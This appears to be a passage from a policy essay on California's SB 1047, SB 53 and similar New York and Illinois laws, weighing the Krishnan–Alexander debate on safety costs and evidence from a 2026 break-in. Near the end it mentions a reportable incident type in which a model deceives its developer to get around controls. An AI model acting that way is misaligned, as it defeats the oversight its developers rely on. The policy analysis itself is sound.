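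Ball (2024), in *SB 1047 is Amended*, called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". Developers would have had to guard against harmful fine-tuning by strangers, but the text did not address what should happen if the protections also made the model worse. They would also have had to tell the attorney general every year how their safety plans might fall short. Ball expected this to force them to admit that open models were less secure, and expected others to use the admission against them.

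These burdens would have been heaviest for models with dangerous capabilities. A developer with good evidence that its model could not materially help to cause a critical harm would have faced much less risk in releasing it. Ball accepted that something like SB 1047 would be among the least burdensome ways to deal with models that really were too dangerous to release openly, but did not think such models existed yet. This part of the dispute depends on the question Krishnan raised about evidence.

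If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, anyone could download a model with a dangerous capability a few months after a company discovers that capability in a closed model. That is a good reason to worry about open models, but SB 1047 would have been a weak answer. Wiener wrote that its duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. A Chinese company could have avoided doing business there and still put its model online for Californians to download. The bill would have deterred mainly American developers, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that Chinese companies were already catching up with them rapidly.

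### Startups and regulatory capture

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would help big technology companies because they have "armies of lawyers" for compliance work, while startups have to pay outside firms. According to Brookings, potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill was that it applied directly to startups, small businesses and academics. The August text put the developer's duties only on whoever did the original training or a fine-tune above the thresholds, although Andreessen Horowitz had written that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law.

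The cost floor did not protect startups from indirect effects. A small company that had built its product on a covered model could have lost access if a court ordered the developer to withdraw the model. It could also have lost a free alternative if a larger company decided not to release an open-weight model.

Andreessen Horowitz was also concerned that competitors could use public records requests to get confidential safety documents, but the August text exempted the protocols and audit reports from such requests. The firm's other business concern was that AI companies would leave California. Wiener replied that people had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and had been wrong.

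Ng also worried about the regulator. The version of the bill he read created a Frontier Model Division with a five-person board, which could issue standards, charge developers fees and change the fine-tuning threshold. He thought the board would be "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture", and that companies hostile to open source would press it to raise the cost of compliance for everyone else.

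This was a reasonable fear about the early bill. In February, a developer that could not make a positive safety determination had to implement all the division's guidance. By August, developers only had to consider the state's guidance, and Mowshowitz (2024) pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the guidance was not mandatory. One of the new board's nine seats was for the open-source community. Ball still expected the guidelines to become rules in practice.

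Large companies could also have gained an advantage without lobbying. Courts would have judged each developer's protocol partly against its competitors', so if the biggest companies adopted expensive procedures, a newcomer might have had to match them. But because of the $100 million floor, only an already rich newcomer would have had this problem.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is some evidence against a stronger version of the capture argument, in which the leading AI companies want safety laws in order to shut out competitors. OpenAI was one of the companies best placed to benefit from such a law, and it would probably have supported the bill if it had expected protection from competition.

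That is only moderate evidence, because OpenAI objected to a state law, not to regulation in general. As Wiener noted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier recommended licensing, which is stricter than anything in SB 1047 and could do more to keep newcomers out. Barmann reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive AI bill then before Congress. A company may support a federal law it expects to shape while opposing a state law it has little control over. Capture can also develop years after a law passes, so a company's position in 2024 is a poor guide to how it would have treated the regulator later.

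The amendments offer better evidence of influence. According to Brookings, Anthropic asked Wiener to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Brookings overstated the limit, since the final text still allowed injunctions without harm. So a company that the bill would have regulated did help rewrite it, but the change weakened enforcement against every developer rather than raising costs for small competitors, which was what Ng had feared.

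## Krishnan and Scott Alexander on what safety rules cost

In late 2025, Krishnan argued with Scott Alexander about the cost of AI safety laws. Alexander writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten and worries much more than Krishnan about AI catastrophe. By then, Newsom had signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, and New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act. Opponents often claimed that such laws would help China overtake the United States.

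### Alexander's estimate

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025, Alexander tried to estimate the cost of safety rules. He looked at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball. These mostly called for the largest companies to publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous capabilities, report alarming results and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

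Alexander treated testing as the main expense. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests on public models, and he guessed that they spent about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work itself. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1 percent. People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested ten times as much, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for independent audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he thought safety advocates would ask for next.

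Alexander estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules made training 2 percent more expensive, the ratio would fall from 10 to about 9.8. He argued that export policy mattered far more, citing projections that the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice if the government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

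His 1 percent estimate holds only for enormous training runs. The same $25 million of testing would add 5 percent to the cost of a $500 million run, before counting staff and delay. A smaller company could test less, though, since SB 53 sets no minimum.

### Expense or delay

Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that he agreed with nearly all of Alexander's points but not with the conclusion. He thought a company could not separate its safety work from everything else it does, because each new requirement gives people more to coordinate and makes the whole organization slower at trying things and improving them. His example was Facebook's legal department, which he put at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees. He thought the strain on the business was far greater than that 2.5 percent share of the staff.

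This is weak evidence, because Krishnan pieced the headcount together from older figures and gave no measure of the strain. He also acknowledged that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

In the comments under the Strange Loop Canon post, Alexander accused Krishnan of counting friction twice, because the labs' tenfold increase was already meant to cover complexity, staff and delay. Alexander was right about the original post, which treated the 1 to 2 percent as the price of hiring evaluators and letting them work. Krishnan then accepted the figure as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but said Alexander was thinking of friction as a tax when it was "a structural limit on velocity".

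Suppose a company releases six models a year, one every 8.7 weeks, and a safety law adds 1 percent to its budget. If the law does nothing else, the company can raise slightly more money and carry on as before. But if the law also delays every release by two weeks, and nobody can start on the next model in the meantime, each cycle takes 10.7 weeks. The company then develops models 19 percent more slowly, even though the law still adds only 1 percent to its budget. If the staff can start on the next model during those two weeks, the company still releases six models a year, each two weeks late.

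So the answer depends on how much other work has to stop while people do the safety work. Neither writer had good evidence about that, since Alexander had an estimate from a few unnamed lab employees and Krishnan had an analogy. Even a 19 percent slowdown would take about five years to erase a one-year lead, if China kept to the original pace. The lead could disappear much sooner if AI starts to speed up its own development, because each lost week would then set progress back more than the last.

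Krishnan also suspected that compliance work would deter the young researchers labs want to hire. A commenter replied that most of this work on frontier models was applied research on testing, which people were generally happy to do.

### The race with China

Alexander thought that Chinese officials did not really believe in superintelligence and had chosen to be a "fast follower". They would accept models a year or two behind while they got ahead at putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. He thought rules about training would hardly affect the competition over those uses. He was more worried about laws like the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination.

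Krishnan did not want to rely on China's current attitude, since its government has often redirected capital quickly when it saw an opportunity. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, already believed in superintelligence. Alexander replied that China was reportedly making its AI companies use Chinese chips even when better Western ones were available, a strange choice for a government expecting superintelligence within five years. Krishnan took the same policy as a sign that China would accept losses now for an advantage later.

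They also disagreed about whether safety rules might help the US. Alexander pointed out that SB 53 made large developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Krishnan accepted that better security could help, but thought the labs already spent heavily on it and saw little sign that Chinese progress depended on stolen models. Both were willing to argue in terms of a race, but Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued that dismantling oversight to win a race does not make countries safer, and that the security problems of AI call for stronger rules.

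Krishnan's own view of the stakes weakens his argument. He wrote that losing the race would leave America like Europe, which is "not that bad", if AI remains an ordinary technology, but that "losing is forever" if AI becomes godlike. A short delay therefore matters most if AI becomes godlike, which is also when an unsafe AI would do the most damage. But Krishnan did not put much weight on AI improving itself without human intervention.

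### 1,024 possible futures

To show how much the result depended on assumptions, Krishnan picked five uncertain factors: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to align, how many companies have the best models, how much regulation slows development, and how long China needs to catch up. He gave each factor four levels, which makes 1,024 combinations, and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to choose probabilities and simulate them all. The result was about −1.5 percent, apparently a slight net harm from regulation.

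Krishnan did not present this as accurate. He noted that there could be a dozen more dimensions and that changing one could affect another. Because a language model made up the probabilities, the number is not evidence about regulation, but the exercise shows how many assumptions an argument about the race requires.

Alexander asked what the −1.5 percent measured. He argued that a future in which rules slow America by 1 or 2 percent should count less against regulation than a future in which unregulated AI kills everyone counts for it. He thought rules were probably neutral or slightly harmful in most futures, but that in a smaller number they would prevent extinction or something similarly terrible. He called cutting the rules to gain 1 or 2 percent "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller".

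Suppose that rules cost 1 unit in every future and a catastrophe costs 1,000. If the rules prevent a catastrophe in one future out of 100, they are a net loss in the other 99, but they save 10 units on average and are easily worth having. If they prevent a catastrophe in only one future out of 10,000, they save a tenth of a unit on average and are not worth it.

Krishnan's last reply was about that second possibility. He agreed with the remark about pennies for some futures, but he doubted that the proposed rules would reduce the risk much. Alexander's argument holds only if the rules reduce it at least a little, but he had spent most of his essay on their cost.

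By this point they did not disagree much about the actual bills. In his post, Krishnan objected that many proposals were "extremely amorphous" and that regulations tend to grow and rarely shrink. But the examples he named were the Colorado act and state laws on deepfakes, training data and chatbot disclosure, none of which is mainly about catastrophic risk. He thought transparency rules, whistleblower protections and red-teaming (attacking a model before release to find its flaws) could all be useful. He did not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act by name, although transparency rules and whistleblower protections are a large part of what SB 53 requires.

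### What the three state laws kept

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The comparison below uses the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For the RAISE Act and SB 315, it uses summaries by two law firms, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

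| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
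| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except as above |

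In December 2026, then, only California's law is in force.

All three states dropped the duty of reasonable care at the center of SB 1047. Under the new laws, a large company must publish and follow a safety plan, but it writes the plan itself and decides how much to promise. The fines are also much smaller. If a company spent $25 billion on computing for one model, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $2.5 billion once there was harm or an imminent threat. The limit under SB 53 is $1 million.

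New York's bill started out closer to SB 1047, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators rewrote it to resemble the law California had passed. Krishnan had made much the same complaint about AI rules in general.

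He had also worried that companies would face many different state laws. This has mostly not happened for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three laws as substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard.

### Evidence on cost and delay

No developer appears to have published what SB 53 costs it or blamed the law for a late release. Indirect evidence suggests the cost is low. The legislature noted in the act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company can meet the law's reporting duty for new models with the documents it already publishes at release. In its document on complying with SB 53 and European rules, OpenAI (2026) kept its existing safety framework as the foundation.

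Safety measures took much more time and computing after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported a 20 percent computing overhead for the new monitoring. If that overhead applied to all of every American developer's computing, Alexander's tenfold lead would shrink to about eightfold.

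This supports Krishnan's view of safety costs. Serious precautions cost OpenAI far more than 1 percent, partly through delay. But no law required the precautions or the delay. OpenAI stopped because its earlier precautions had failed, so some of the delay is better attributed to having had too little safety before.

The law could still impose these costs. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that OpenAI had warned in September 2025 that California might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", the same comparison Krishnan had made about SB 1047. Less than a year later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI said such safeguards had brought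 "great cost and delays to frontier research". Alexander's estimate did not include costs like these.

He was right about audits, which Illinois made compulsory about eight months after his essay. Krishnan could fairly call that an example of the ratchet, since each law gives the next legislature something to build on. The Colorado AI Act is a counterexample. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how X.AI sued in April 2026, a federal court blocked enforcement within weeks, and Colorado lawmakers advanced a narrower replacement.

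### Evidence on safety

The break-in was an early test of whether SB 53 would get dangerous events reported to the state, and the law did badly. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. In February a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

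*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law did not cover the break-in. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this both happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state would often have to investigate to find out whether those conditions hold, although the point of a report is to start an investigation. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably would not have covered the break-in either.

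Even an incident report requires little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Attorney General Bonta sought far more than that from OpenAI by subpoena.

So far this fits Krishnan's doubt about whether the proposed rules would reduce catastrophic risk. It is weaker as an argument against SB 1047, because some of what California dropped might have helped. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in only because OpenAI let them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to check whether OpenAI was following its safety protocol. Wiener said SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but that is his reading of his own bill, and an audit might not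 have prevented it.

Arnold and Llerena suggested changes that would also ease some of Krishnan's worry about delay. They wanted states to collect reports on many more incidents, including ones that harmed nobody, but to give companies more time to report all but the most severe. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and the details after fixing the problem.
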